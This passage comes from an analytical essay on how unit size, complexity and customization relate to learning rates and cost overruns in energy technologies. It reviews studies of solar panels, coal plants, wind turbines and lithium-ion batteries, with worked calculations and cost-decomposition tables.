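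| Technology | Place in the grid | Typical size of one unit |
|---|---|---|
| LED lamp | Type 1: simple and standardized | 10 watts |
| Solar panel | Type 1: simple and standardized | a few hundred watts |
| Rooftop solar system | Type 2: mass-customized | several kilowatts |
| Car | Type 2: design-intensive | 100 kilowatts |
| Wind turbine | Type 2: design-intensive | several megawatts |
| Building retrofit | Type 3: customized | one building |
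| Biomass power plant | Type 3: customized | tens of megawatts |
| Combined-cycle gas plant | Type 3: complex | hundreds of megawatts |
| Nuclear plant | Type 3: complex and customized | about a gigawatt per reactor |

For most of these technologies, the grid and a ranking by size give the same order. Building retrofits are the clearest exception. Malhotra and Schmidt expect them to improve more slowly than large wind turbines, because crews have to work out each building afresh, while turbine makers can reuse most of a design. A forecaster who looked only at unit cost would expect the reverse, since insulating a house might cost tens of thousands of dollars and a large turbine costs millions. The grid also puts biomass and gas plants together in the slowest group, for different reasons, even though a biomass plant is often a tenth the size of a gas plant.

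Complexity and customization make it harder for engineers to apply what they learn from one unit to the next. Nobody can fully simulate a very complex plant or test it in a laboratory, so its designers learn much of what they need only after it is running, and they may wait years to use the lesson in another plant. With a customized technology, some of the knowledge gained at one site is useless at another. For example, experience of burning rice husks may not help much with wood chips.

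A technology's position in the grid can change. Early wind turbine designs varied with the local wind, but manufacturers later settled on common platforms and adapted details such as blade coatings to the climate. Schmidt suggested that smaller reactors could, at best, move nuclear power from the worst corner of the grid toward the middle. In this framework, smaller unit size matters mainly because it might make a design simpler or easier to standardize.

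A simple design may not be enough for fast learning either. In the interview, Schmidt described unpublished work in which high learning rates seemed to require some complexity in the manufacturing process. Stone axes and solar panels both have simple designs, but making an axe takes perhaps five steps, which leaves little to improve. Making a solar panel takes hundreds of steps, and engineers can improve many of them. If this is right, the products most likely to improve quickly are those with simple designs and complex manufacturing processes.

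The main weakness of the grid is that people place technologies on it by judgment, and Malhotra and Schmidt already knew which technologies had become cheap. They call for measures that would give other researchers the same answers. One partial remedy is to score technologies that have no cost history yet. In *Projecting future costs of direct air capture for deep decarbonization*, Sievert, Schmidt and Steffen (2023) asked experts to rate the components of three kinds of machine that remove carbon dioxide from the air, then assigned each component a learning rate to match. They concluded that none of the three was likely to get below $100 per ton, even at a scale of billions of tons. *Considering technology characteristics to project future costs of direct air capture* (2024) checks this method against past data, then applies it to the same problem. Schmidt thinks the grid can distinguish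 a learning rate of about 10% from one of more than 20%, but not 12% from 15%.

### Cost overruns in electricity projects

Researchers can also compare technologies by the cost overruns of large projects, the percentage by which final cost exceeds budget. An overrun measures the error in the budget, so an expensive technology can still have small overruns if its builders estimate well. But overruns are also related to learning. Grist's *Wind and solar are much less financially risky than other power projects* notes that delayed solar projects in one large sample tended to cost less, probably because panel prices were falling while the builders waited.

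*Risk, innovation, electricity infrastructure and construction cost overruns* (Sovacool, Gilbert and Nugent, 2014) covers 401 electricity projects built in 57 countries between 1936 and 2014. More than three-quarters went over budget, and the average overrun was 66%. Solar and wind farms, which averaged under 40 megawatts, had far smaller overruns than dams (1,865 megawatts on average) and nuclear plants (987 megawatts). But overruns did not always increase with size, since nuclear plants were about half the size of dams and overran by a larger percentage.

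The evidence is less clear on whether larger projects of the same type do worse. Wilson and colleagues examined 350 electricity generation projects and found that overruns tended to rise with size for hydroelectric, nuclear and thermal plants (those that burn fuel) and to fall with size for solar and wind. They attribute the decrease for solar and wind to modular construction, because a larger solar farm mostly repeats the same standard units. Sovacool and colleagues found the same pattern for hydroelectric, solar and wind projects, but they found no effect of size for nuclear plants and fewer overruns for larger thermal plants.

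The contradictory results come from largely the same data. Wilson and colleagues cite a companion paper on the 401 projects, *An international comparative assessment of construction cost overruns for electricity infrastructure*, for their 350. These are probably the same sample without its transmission lines. The results must therefore differ mostly because of the analysis, so the claim that large nuclear and thermal projects are riskier than smaller ones of the same type looks fragile. The advantage of solar and wind over nuclear holds in both analyses.

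### The 2025 update

Benjamin Sovacool and Hanee Ryu published a larger study in 2025, with 662 energy projects in 83 countries. pv magazine's *Nuclear power carries highest investment risk, solar shows lowest, say US researchers* (2025) and Power Magazine's *Beyond Traditional Controls* give the average overruns:

| Type of project | Average cost overrun |
|---|---|
| Nuclear | 102.5% |
| Hydroelectric | 36.7% |
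| Geothermal | 20.7% |
| Carbon capture | 14.9% |
| Bioenergy | 10.7% |
| Fossil-fuel plants | 9.7% |
| Hydrogen | 6.4% |
| Wind | 5.2% |
| Solar panels | −2.2% |
| Transmission lines | −3.6% |

Delays follow a similar order. Nuclear plants finished 35 months late on average and dams 27 months, while solar farms and transmission lines were about on time.

The average overrun for all projects was 41%, higher than for any type except nuclear, so nuclear plants raise it a great deal. The drop from 66% in the older sample may therefore be due more to the mix of projects than to better management. In total, the projects cost about two-thirds more than their combined budgets. This is well above the 41% average, so the projects with larger budgets must have overrun by larger percentages.

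Sovacool and Ryu also found that overruns rise sharply for projects above 1,561 megawatts. Ryu told Hurley, who covered the study for Boston University, that this might be a reason to reconsider how countries plan large energy projects. The threshold is hard to apply to solar and wind because few farms are close to that size. It may mostly separate dams and nuclear plants from other energy projects.

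Unit size is a poor predictor of the order in the middle of the table. Geothermal plants are usually much smaller than fossil-fuel plants, yet their average overrun is twice as high. The need for customization is a plausible explanation, since drillers face different rock at every site. Transmission lines are large and expensive but repeat the same towers and cables for many kilometers, and they have the best record of all. Fossil-fuel plants do better than either size or the need for customization would suggest, since they are large and, in the case of combined-cycle gas plants, complex. Builders may have had enough practice to budget for them accurately.

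### Flyvbjerg's ranking and the trouble with IT

Bent Flyvbjerg, an Oxford researcher, studies large projects in energy and many other fields. He told CleanTechnica (2024) that his group's database had grown from 258 projects to more than 16,000. Solar projects have the best cost record of any type in the database, followed among energy projects by transmission lines, wind farms and fossil-fuel plants, according to Inside Climate News' *What Lego—Yes, Lego—Can Teach Us About Avoiding Energy Project Boondoggles*. Lowy Institute's *Why big projects fail* lists the types with the worst records as nuclear power, the Olympic Games, IT, hydroelectric dams and defense. These projects overrun more often, and their largest overruns are much larger.

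In *Four Ways to Scale Up*, Flyvbjerg (2021) attributes success to modularity and speed. He argues that people rarely get something right the first time, so a project should consist of parts that its builders can repeat and improve. His favorite example is the Madrid metro, whose planners used one modular design for every station and beat the industry's usual cost and completion time. Speed helps because a shorter project leaves less time for something to go wrong. In Saïd Business School's *How to slash megaprojects cost while boosting delivery speed*, Flyvbjerg puts the risk of a pandemic at 10% to 15% during a long project but 3% during one that takes three years. These figures amount to about 1% a year. The same reasoning applies to recessions, elections and changes in regulation.

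The metro, like a long-distance pipeline, is modular but large. Its planners had to fit the tunnels to the ground but could standardize the stations. But one successful metro is not enough evidence to tell how much of the saving came from modular design and how much from good management or favorable ground.

IT projects are harder to reconcile with the idea that size predicts performance. They involve little heavy construction, and copying software costs almost nothing. Yet strategy+business' *Why do large projects go over budget?* reports from Flyvbjerg's data that 18% of IT projects overrun by more than 50%, and that the average overrun in this group is 447%. Even if every other IT project finished exactly on budget, the average overrun across all IT projects would be about 80%.

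Malhotra and Schmidt's two properties, customization and complexity, fit this record better than physical size does. A new payroll or hospital records system usually has to suit one organization's rules and work with its older software, where a change in one place can cause failures in another. In both respects it is much like a nuclear plant. The makers of a phone app, by contrast, do not have to rebuild it for each of the millions of people who download it. The overrun figures cover custom projects, so they are weak evidence about the cost of making further copies of finished software.

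### How independent the results are

The studies' findings agree most closely on the extremes. Solar panels have high learning rates and small cost overruns, while nuclear plants have low learning rates and large overruns. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the comparisons draw on much of the same history. Sweerts and colleagues and Malhotra and Schmidt both took learning rates from the published literature, and both samples include solar and nuclear power. Nuclear power is also one of the extreme cases in Wilson and colleagues' data. A fourth study of energy technologies would probably find a similar pattern just because it included solar and nuclear power.

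The overrun studies overlap even more. Sovacool's 2025 sample starts in the same year as the 2014 sample and probably includes many of the same projects, so it extends the earlier evidence more than it tests it. In 2023, Wilson and other colleagues used granularity to assess £72.9 billion of green recovery spending in France, Germany, South Korea and the United Kingdom, but they applied the 2020 findings without retesting them.

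Flyvbjerg's database comes closest to an independent check, because a different group assembled it and it covers many kinds of projects outside energy, though it probably includes some of the same power plants. It also ranks solar best and nuclear near the worst for staying on budget. It contains the cases that unit size predicts least well, too. IT projects rank near the bottom with nuclear plants and dams, while roads, which are large but repetitive, are among the projects that stay closest to budget.

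## What the cross-technology correlations can and cannot show

Small technologies had higher learning rates than large ones in both of the main comparisons, but neither was an experiment. The technologies differ in many ways besides size, and their learning rates come from studies with different methods. Some of the resulting errors exaggerate the advantage of small units, and others understate it.

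### Separating learning from larger units

Wilson warns that learning rates are likely to include savings from larger units if the data cover the decades when a technology's units were growing. Wilson also found that an industry's fastest growth can follow the growth in unit size by up to 20 years. A forecaster who fits a curve to the earlier period may therefore expect savings that have already run out.

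Healey (2015), in *Separating Economies of Scale and Learning Effects in Technology Cost Improvements*, measured the problem in 16 datasets on energy technologies. The method, called descaling, has four steps:

1. Take the scale exponent α (from the rule that a unit's cost is proportional to capacity^α) from earlier studies of the technology.
2. For each year, calculate how much the change in average unit size would have changed the cost per kilowatt by itself. The factor is (this year's size ÷ last year's size)^(α − 1).
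3. Remove that effect from the actual change in cost.
4. Plot the remaining cost against the cumulative number of units and fit a learning rate.

For example, suppose a power plant costs $1,000 per kilowatt one year and $880 the next, while the average unit doubles in size. If α is 0.85, the larger size alone would have lowered the cost to $901, so only $21 of the $120 drop could be due to learning.

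| Technology | Change in average unit size | Ordinary learning rate | Scale savings removed, per doubling of capacity | Descaled learning rate, per doubling of units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coal plants | 32-fold increase | 13.4% | 4.7% | 13.6% |
| Danish wind turbines | 18-fold increase | 7.9% | 4.5% | 10.6% |
| Solar modules | 4-fold increase | 22.6% | 12.3% | 16.5% |
| Combined-cycle gas plants | 2-fold increase | 4.5% | −1.3% | −1.6% |
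| Heat pumps | halved | 13.8% | 24.8% | 21.4% |
| Median of all 16 datasets | | 6.5% | 2.4% | about 3% |

The median rate fell by more than half. The rate for heat pumps rose because the pumps got smaller, which by itself would have raised their cost per kilowatt. Coal's rate ended up about the same. Removing the scale savings lowered it, but counting units instead of megawatts raised it again, because the number of plants doubled less often than their total capacity.

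Large technologies have often become cheaper through larger units, so their ordinary learning rates probably overstate how much they gained from experience and hide part of the small technologies' advantage. But the size of the correction depends on α, and published estimates for nuclear plants alone range from 0.25 to 1.15. Healey's median descaled rate was about 1% using the strongest published scale economies for each technology and 13% using the weakest.

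Healey also worked on Wilson and colleagues' comparison, in which the relationship with unit size remained after descaling. Healey's earlier figures show how much such a result can depend on a few poor performers. A line fitted to 14 of the 16 datasets (excluding ethanol and liquefied natural gas, which are fuels) falls by about 8 percentage points for each tenfold increase in unit size. Without the three nuclear datasets and flue-gas desulfurization, the line for the remaining ten falls by about 2 points, with an R² of 0.14. If there were no underlying relationship, ten data points would still give an R² at least that high more than a quarter of the time.

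Pratama, Gidden and colleagues (2025), in *Learning, economies of scale, and knowledge gap effects*, estimated the savings from learning and scale together instead of taking α from other studies. Their model also includes a penalty for units that grow faster than the builders' experience allows. For onshore wind, each doubling in the number of turbines cut costs by 4.7%, and each doubling in turbine size cut them by 13.5%. The ordinary learning rate of 8.9% combines both effects.

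Solar farms also benefit from scale, but at the level of the project. Pratama and colleagues found that costs fell by 22% with each doubling in the number of panels and by a similar percentage with each doubling in panels per project. The ordinary learning rate for large solar farms, 27%, therefore includes savings from building bigger farms, which in this case biases the comparison in favor of the small technology.

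When unit size and cumulative production rise together, it is very hard to separate their effects. Healey tried to estimate both and found that the correlation between the two was often above 0.9. Pratama and colleagues' result for offshore wind may have the same problem. They estimated that each doubling in the number of turbines raised costs by 28% and each doubling in turbine size cut them by 48%. Large opposite estimates are a common symptom of two variables that move together, although part of the cost increase is real, because developers moved into deeper water farther from shore.

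### Prices, time windows and the choice of unit

Many learning rates use prices because manufacturers rarely publish their costs. Glenk, Meier and Reichelstein (2021), in *Cost Dynamics of Clean Energy Technologies*, found that solar module prices fell by 21% per doubling from 1976 to 2008 and by 39% from 2008 to 2019. For most of 2008 to 2013, manufacturers sold modules below cost because Chinese companies had expanded their factories quickly during a recession. Such prices make a small technology seem to have improved faster than it did, but probably not by much. An analysis of company accounts that Glenk and colleagues cite found that core manufacturing costs also fell by 38% per doubling in those years. The choice of currency can also affect the learning rate, by up to 16 percentage points in one study they cite.

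The choice of years can reverse the sign of a learning rate. Desulfurization equipment, one of the worst performers in Wilson and colleagues' data, had an ordinary learning rate of −27% from 1969 to 1986 but +15% from 1986 to 2005 in Healey's data. Healey notes that engineers enlarged the equipment almost as soon as it came onto the market, which may have left them little time to fix design flaws. Its early cost increases could therefore be due more to how quickly engineers enlarged it than to its size.

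Changes like this are common. In *The paradox of faster learning and slower cost reduction as technologies mature*, Wang, Jakhmola and colleagues compared each technology's early phase with its phase of accelerating growth. The learning rate rose in 35 of 49 cases, but the yearly fall in cost sped up in only 25 of 51. Comparisons will therefore favor small technologies if researchers tend to measure them during rapid growth.

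Data for large technologies also tend to cover fewer doublings of cumulative capacity. Sweerts and colleagues recommend data that span a roughly hundredfold increase, or about seven doublings. Healey's data cover 13 doublings for solar systems but only about two for nuclear plants in developed countries and just over one for hydroelectric plants. One unusually expensive project can change a rate based on so few doublings. This mostly adds scatter, which makes any real relationship with size harder to see.

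The definition of a unit matters much more for some technologies than for others. Treating a coal station of four 500-megawatt generators as a single unit lowers the learning rate predicted by Sweerts and colleagues' line by only about 1 percentage point. For solar power, the line predicts about 19% if the unit is a 300-watt panel but 11% if it is a 100-megawatt farm. The actual rate in their data is 23%, so solar fits the line fairly well only if the unit is a panel.

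### What else differs between small and large technologies

Size is hard to separate from purpose in Sweerts and colleagues' sample. Their published averages and confidence intervals imply that whether a technology uses, stores or supplies energy accounts, on its own, for about 21% of the variation in learning rates. Unit size, measured as capacity in kilowatts, accounts for 22%, so a technology's purpose predicts its learning rate about as well as its size does.

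Large technologies also tend to need more customization. Developers usually take the best sites first, so later projects can cost more even if the builders have improved, and safety regulators may require changes that make a reactor more expensive. These factors make large technologies appear to improve slowly, but whether that counts as an error depends on how the correlation is used. If large plants nearly always need site work, a forecaster can use size to predict slow improvement without knowing the cause. A company that plans to shrink its reactors does need to know the cause, because shrinking them may not help if each one still needs its own foundations and safety review.

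Hu, Harris and colleagues, in *Technology modularity shapes latecomer cost convergence in renewables*, link modularity to the way solar and onshore wind costs converged across countries. They used a statistical model to extend cost records from 45 countries to more than 160. Even with that many countries, comparing only two technologies cannot separate the effect of modularity from the effects of unit size, materials and the work needed at each site, which also differ between solar and wind.

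Failures may also be missing from the data, because a researcher can calculate a learning rate only for a technology that sold long enough to leave a record. A gadget that never gets cheaper may disappear after a few years, while governments may keep a large technology going despite rising costs. Suppose the true learning rates of small and large technologies both average 13%, with a standard deviation of 9 points. If every small technology with a rate below 10% went unrecorded, the remaining small ones would average 18%. If only half of those below 10% went unrecorded, the rest would average 15%. The gap on Sweerts and colleagues' line between a 10-kilowatt unit and a 100-megawatt one is 6 points, so missing failures could in principle explain much of it, but nobody knows how many there are.

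### Costs that fall for other reasons

All these comparisons assume that a learning rate measures learning. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down*, review several reasons to doubt this, including an argument that the economist William Nordhaus published in 2014. Suppose producers learn nothing from production. Cost falls at a steady rate h for outside reasons, such as better materials from another industry, while cumulative production x grows at a steady rate g:

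C = C₀ · e^(−ht) and x = e^(gt)

The second equation gives t = ln(x)/g. Substituting this into the first gives

C = C₀ · x^(−h/g)

If unit cost falls at a rate h regardless of production, and cumulative production grows at a rate g, the data will fit Wright's law with an exponent of h/g. If h is 5% a year and g is 20%, the exponent is 0.25 and the apparent learning rate is 16%, but a government that paid to double production would not reduce unit cost at all. If there is also real learning, with exponent b, the fitted exponent is b + h/g, so the estimated learning rate is too high.

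Causation can also run from cost to production. Suppose cost falls at a rate h for reasons unrelated to production, each 1% fall in cost raises sales by 3%, and nothing else affects sales. Production then grows at 3h, and the fitted exponent is h/3h, or one third, whatever the value of h. This implies a learning rate of 21%, although production has no effect on cost. Lafond and colleagues cite a simulation by the economist Peter Thompson in which cost depended only on time and random disturbances. When lower costs increased sales, the standard regression showed an effect of experience that did not exist.

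These errors do not necessarily favor small technologies. If outside progress lowers every technology's cost by 3% a year, one whose production grows at 30% a year has a false learning rate of 7%, and one that grows at 10% has a false rate of 19%. Small technologies often spread faster, so equal outside progress would give them lower false learning rates than large ones. Outside progress could produce the pattern in the data only if it helped small technologies much more than large ones. That may be true of some, such as solar panels, which benefited from the chip industry's work on silicon.

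Lafond and colleagues looked for a case in which demand did not depend on cost and found one in American military production during World War II. The armed forces ordered weapons based on needs at the front. Production also rose quickly and then fell, which let the researchers separate the effects of experience and time. For example, Ford's monthly output of one armored car peaked in September 1943 and had dropped sharply by the next spring, but the labor needed per car kept falling.

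The data include 152 monthly records of labor productivity and the unit costs of more than 500 products. Experience and a general time trend each accounted for about half of the average fall in cost. The journal version, *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down* (2022), reports a similar split. If the same were true of a technology with a 20% learning rate, doubling cumulative production would by itself cut costs by about 11%. But the effect of experience varied widely between products, and wartime factories may not be a good guide to modern ones. The data cannot show whether experience lowered costs through practice on the job or through research that grew along with production.

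### Predicting a single learning rate

Even if the correlation were free of all these errors, it would say little about any one technology. The width of the likely range follows from two figures that Sweerts and colleagues published, the R² of 0.22 and the average learning rate of 16%, with a 95% confidence interval of 3 points either way:

1. For 41 technologies, that interval implies a standard deviation of 3 × √41 ÷ 2.02, or about 9.5 points.
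2. Unit size accounts for 22% of the variance, so the standard deviation around the fitted line is 9.5 × √0.78, or about 8.4 points.
3. A 95% range for one new technology is therefore about 2.02 × 8.4, or 17 points, on either side of the line.

A new 10-kilowatt technology has an expected learning rate of 17%, but its actual rate could be anywhere from 0% to 34%. After 20 doublings, its cost could be unchanged or about 4,000 times lower. For a 100-megawatt technology, the range is −6% to 28%. Without knowing a technology's size, a forecaster would use the overall average of 16%, plus or minus 19 points. Knowing the size narrows that margin only to 17 points.

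The relationship is unlikely to be due to chance, since the same figures give a slope between about 0.6 and 2.4 points per tenfold change in size. But the scatter is so large that a 10-kilowatt technology would have a higher learning rate than a 100-megawatt one only about 70% of the time. If the scatter is independent from one technology to the next, however, 20 small technologies would have a higher average rate than 20 large ones about 99% of the time. A government that funds dozens of technologies could therefore reasonably favor small ones, while an investor in a single company should put much more weight on other evidence.

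### Designs that could isolate the effect of size

A study of cause and effect would need unit size to change while everything else stayed about the same. Sweerts and colleagues suggest looking within individual technologies, and Healey's data on Danish wind turbines allow a rough test. The average turbine grew from about 40 kilowatts in 1981 to 790 in 2000, with most of the growth after 1990. The descaled learning rate was 12% from 1981 to 1990 and 13% from 1990 to 2000, so the larger turbines did not slow learning in any obvious way. But the fitted line across technologies predicts a drop of only about 2 percentage points for the 18-fold increase, which is too small to detect in two decades of data from one country.

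Sudden policy changes could provide a better test. If a government began to subsidize only turbines below a certain capacity, researchers could compare learning rates before and after the change, and with those in a country without such a rule. *Non-Constant Learning Rates in Retrospective Experience Curve Analyses* comes closer to such a test by calculating learning rates for eight energy technologies, including efficient lighting, with known histories of federal and state support. But like the wartime study, it concerns the effect of deployment on cost and does not isolate the effect of unit size on the learning rate.

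Researchers could also publish a predicted learning rate for each new technology, based only on its unit size, and check the predictions later. This would prevent them from choosing the unit or the years after seeing the results, and keep the failures in the data. Sievert and colleagues' projections for direct air capture are somewhat similar, but they rest on expert ratings of the components instead of unit size.

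Such a test would need a little over 30 technologies of around 10 kilowatts and as many of around 100 megawatts to have an 80% chance of detecting a 6-point gap. By comparison, Sweerts and colleagues' sample has 41 technologies of all sizes. Researchers would then have to wait for each technology to go through several doublings of production, which could take decades for the large ones.

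## Single technologies taken apart: solar panels, coal plants and batteries

A learning rate describes how fast a technology got cheaper but does not separate the causes. Researchers can study a single technology and estimate how much each change in its design, materials or factory saved. This avoids comparing technologies that have little in common. It also helps show whether a small product became cheap because it was small.

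### Splitting a cost change between its causes

The method starts with an equation that gives cost in terms of things engineers can measure. The difficulty is that these things change at the same time and multiply one another. For example, the silicon in a solar panel costs

cost = kilograms used × price per kilogram

Suppose the amount of silicon falls from 2 kilograms to 1 and its price falls from $80 to $20 per kilogram. The cost of the silicon then falls by $140, from $160 to $20. Using less silicon accounts for $80 of that drop if the amount changed first, but only $20 if the price changed first, because silicon was already cheap by then. Neither order is correct when both changes happened gradually over the same years.

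*Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* splits the overlap evenly, which means valuing each change at the average of the other variable's old and new levels. The lower amount then accounts for 1 × $50, or $50, and the lower price for 1.5 × $60, or $90. Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik (2018), in *Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules*, use logarithms instead. When a cost is a product of several factors, the part of the change due to one factor is

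L · ln(new value of the factor ÷ old value), where L = (C₂ − C₁) ÷ (ln C₂ − ln C₁)

and C₁ and C₂ are the old and new costs. In the example, the amount halved once and the price halved twice, so they account for one third and two thirds of the drop, or $47 and $93. Most technologies have several such costs added together. The researchers apply the formula to each one and then add up the results for each variable.

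### Solar panels

Kavlak and colleagues' equation adds three kinds of cost: silicon, other materials such as glass and metal paste, and costs that depend on factory size, such as labor, electricity and equipment. The cost per watt is this sum divided by the panel's power and by the share of production that is not faulty. Kavlak and colleagues assume that factory costs per panel are proportional to K^(−0.27), where K is the factory's yearly output of panels, so doubling output cuts these costs by 17% per panel.

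In 2015 dollars, panels cost $29.07 per watt in 1980, $4.08 in 2001 and $1.08 in 2012.

| Variable | Share of the fall, 1980–2001 | Share of the fall, 2001–2012 | Share of the fall, 1980–2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency of the panel | 24% | 12% | 23% |
| Cost of other materials | 22% | 14% | 21% |
| Price of silicon | 18% | 3% | 16% |
| Amount of silicon used | 15% | 8% | 14% |
| Area of each silicon wafer | 11% | 16% | 11% |
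| Size of the factory | 8% | 36% | 11% |
| Share of production without faults | 7% | 7% | 7% |
| Factory costs not explained by size | −5% | 4% | −4% |

Larger factories contributed most to the fall in solar panel costs after 2001. The typical factory's annual output rose from about 81,000 panels (13 megawatts) to 3.4 million (1,000 megawatts), so part of what looks like an advantage of small units came from building very large factories. Unit size and factory size are connected, because a factory can make millions of panels only if each one is small enough for millions to be useful.

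The 11% share for the whole period understates the importance of larger factories because it is measured in dollars, and most of the dollar fall in cost came before 2001, when panels were expensive. Larger factories account for about a fifth of the fall when it is measured proportionally, as in a learning rate. Their contribution may shrink in the future, however. Factory costs made up only 35% of a panel's cost in 2012, so by the same equation another tenfold increase in factory size would make panels about 16% cheaper.

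The panels also grew. Kavlak and colleagues' figures imply that a typical panel produced about 60 watts in 1980 and 300 in 2012, because it became larger and more efficient. Larger wafers saved money much as larger boilers do, since some assembly costs do not depend on area. Solar panels, the standard example of a granular technology, therefore also benefited from unit scale economies.

### Coal plants

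Coal power is the usual example of a lumpy technology that improved by growing. Wilson and colleagues attribute almost three quarters of its fall in cost from 1908 to 1970 to larger plants, but the figures in *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* support a smaller share. Construction cost per kilowatt fell to 20.5% of its starting level over those years. Larger generating units alone would have lowered it to 58.5%. This is about half of the fall if one considers size on its own, and about a third with the logarithmic method. (Dividing 58.5 by the total fall of 79.5 gives 74%, so the higher figure may come from mistaking the part of the cost that remained for the part saved.)

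Even the one-third share is uncertain, because it relies on an exponent that the economists Paul Joskow and Nancy Rose estimated from plants built between 1960 and 1980. Depending on how they grouped the plants, their estimates ranged from larger units costing much less per kilowatt to larger units costing more. Across that range, the growth in unit size could explain most of the fall in costs from 1908 to 1970 or could have raised costs.

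Construction is also only one part of the cost of electricity. From 1902 to 1970, the full cost of a kilowatt-hour from coal fell by 90%:

| Cause | Share of the fall |
|---|---|
| Plants turned more of the coal's energy into electricity | 55% |
| Plants ran for more of the year | 26% |
| Construction became cheaper | 12% |
| Operation and maintenance became cheaper | 11% |
| Everything else | −4% |

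If larger units account for a third to a half of the savings in construction, they account directly for only 4% to 6% of the fall in the cost of electricity. They may also have lowered the cost by making plants more efficient, which the calculation does not measure separately. But plants ran for more of the year partly because people found more uses for electricity, which has little to do with plant size.

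Construction costs for coal plants doubled between 1970 and 1987. New units got smaller, which made each kilowatt more expensive, and plants needed pollution controls. Joskow and Rose estimated that sulfur scrubbers added about 15% to the cost of a plant. Between 1989 and 2006, units grew again, but construction costs still rose by 45%.

Fuel also sets a lower limit on the cost of coal power that solar panels lack. The average efficiency of American coal plants has stayed at 32% to 34% since about 1960, and the price of coal has fluctuated for over a century without a clear trend. Fuel makes up about 40% of the total cost, according to *How predictable is technological progress?* (2015), so even if plants cost nothing to build and run, coal power would be only about 60% cheaper at the same fuel price. This limit does not depend on unit size, because a small coal plant would also have to buy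 fuel.

### Wind turbines

Wind turbines also became cheaper as they grew, but factories make them by the thousand. At the rates Pratama and colleagues estimated for onshore wind, the 18-fold growth of the average Danish turbine between 1981 and 2000 would cut costs by about 45%. If turbines stayed at their original size, their number would have to increase about 6,000-fold to cut costs as much.

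The estimates come from a statistical model rather than an engineering equation, and may not apply well to early Danish turbines. Still, they suggest that a forecaster who expected wind power to improve mainly by repeating a small design would have missed most of the savings. Manufacturers could combine the two strategies by introducing a larger model and then making thousands of copies of it.

### Batteries

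A lithium-ion cell is even smaller than a solar panel. Ziegler and Trancik (2020), in *Re-examining rates of lithium-ion battery technology improvement and cost decline*, compared 25 series of costs and prices and found that cells had become about 97% cheaper per kilowatt-hour since 1991. From 1992 to 2016 the price fell by an average of 13% a year, with a learning rate of 20%. Earlier studies had found learning rates from 14% to 30%. Simple projections from those studies' data showed cells reaching $75 per kilowatt-hour as early as 2009 or as late as 2027.

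Battery cells became more compact as well as cheaper, which matters a great deal in a phone or a car. When Ziegler and Trancik counted energy density as part of what the buyer gets, their estimate of the learning rate rose to 27%.

In *Determinants of lithium-ion battery technology cost decline*, Ziegler, Song and Trancik (2021) analyzed why the cost fell for one common type of lithium-ion battery, a cylindrical cell slightly larger than an AA battery. Its manufacturing cost dropped from about $810 per kilowatt-hour in the late 1990s to $210 in the early 2010s. The largest share of the decline, 38%, came from storing more charge in the same space. Cell capacity rose from 1.7 to 3.1 ampere-hours, so the can and the labor cost less per unit of energy. Cheaper materials for the cathode, the positive electrode, contributed 18%.

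Larger factories contributed only about 8%, much less than for solar panels after 2001, but the typical battery factory grew only about fourfold, from 27 million to 120 million cells a year. The estimate is also rough. Together with other savings in factory costs, the contribution is 14%, with a plausible range of 1% to 26%.

Recent battery prices have been less steady. BloombergNEF's *Lithium-Ion Battery Pack Prices Fall to $108 Per Kilowatt-Hour* (2025), an annual survey by an energy research firm, predicted another fall in 2026. Kothari's *EV And Energy Storage Battery Prices Shot Up For The First Time* reports that the average price of a pack (cells with their casing and electronics) instead rose by 5% to $117, the second increase since the survey began in 2010. The rise is measured from a 2025 price of $111 rather than $108, according to EconoTimes' *Lithium-Ion Battery Pack Costs Rise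 5% to $117 per Kilowatt-Hour in 2026* (2026), probably because the earlier figure was adjusted for inflation. Packs are still 92% cheaper than in 2010.

Kothari says the reasons include American tariffs, new Chinese taxes and high demand for batteries that store power for the grid. Raw materials may also have contributed, since lithium cost more than twice as much at the start of 2026 as a year earlier, according to the IEA, an intergovernmental energy agency. These factors don't imply that cells became harder to make.

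### Research or repetition?

Both research teams also sorted the savings by the activity that produced them. They counted a change as research and development if it needed a laboratory or an experimental production line, and as learning by doing if it was a small improvement from routine production.

| Source of savings | Solar panels, 1980–2012 | Battery cells, late 1990s to early 2010s |
|---|---|---|
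| Research and development | 59% | 54% |
| Economies of scale | 22% | nearly 30% |
| Learning by doing | 7% | 2% |
| Other | about 12% | 14% |

These results offer evidence about why small units improve quickly, which the correlations between size and learning rates cannot provide. If the main reason were that workers got more practice at making them, learning by doing should account for a large share of the savings. Instead, most of the savings came from research, and much of the rest from scale. Small units could still have helped, since a laboratory can make and test a new battery cell far more cheaply than a new power plant. But that explanation would apply to any product that is cheap to test, whether or not it is mass-produced.

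Production may also have lowered costs indirectly, because a growing market gives companies a reason to build larger factories and pay for research. Kavlak and colleagues estimate that policies to expand the market encouraged the activities behind about 60% of the fall in solar costs. This assumes that private companies produced half of the gains from research. If they produced none, the share would be about a third. The researchers also attribute at most 23% of the fall to other industries, mainly chipmaking, which supplied silicon and manufacturing know-how.

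All these shares depend on judgment. For example, Ziegler and colleagues divided the savings from cheaper cathode materials equally among research, economies of scale and other causes, because they could not separate them. Research nearly always remained the largest cause when they tried other divisions. Its lead over learning by doing is so large that moderate changes in the definitions would probably not reverse it.

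The choice of equation can matter more. A 2006 study by Gregory Nemet attributed 46% of the fall in solar costs from 1980 to 2001 to larger factories, while Kavlak and colleagues attribute 8% of the fall over the same period to them. Nemet let factory size affect all costs, whereas Kavlak and colleagues let it affect only costs other than materials, although more strongly.

In *How Did Solar Cells Get So Cheap?*, Green (2019) objects that the method overlooks chance meetings of people and events, without which solar power would probably still be expensive. This is a fair criticism of the method as history, because the equation can estimate how much a larger factory reduced costs but not whether anyone would have built it if a few people had chosen differently.

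### Factory-made parts and site work

The solar figures so far cover only the panel, but by 2021 area and infrastructure made up the largest part of a solar installation's cost, according to *Challenges for the future of tandem photovoltaics* (2021). Cutting the cost of materials by 20% would therefore make solar power at most 4% cheaper per watt. Making panels 20% more efficient could save about 17%, because each watt would also need less land and supporting equipment. Some factory improvements therefore also reduce the cost of site work.

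Other site costs depend on local conditions. Atouife and Jenkins note that costs such as permits and labor for home solar systems are much higher in the United States than in Germany or Australia, although panels are traded worldwide. No consistent records exist to trace these costs as far back as panel costs. BloombergNEF's *Battery Storage Costs Hit Record Lows* (2026) also gives poorer sun and wind at project sites as one reason solar and wind power became more expensive in 2025.

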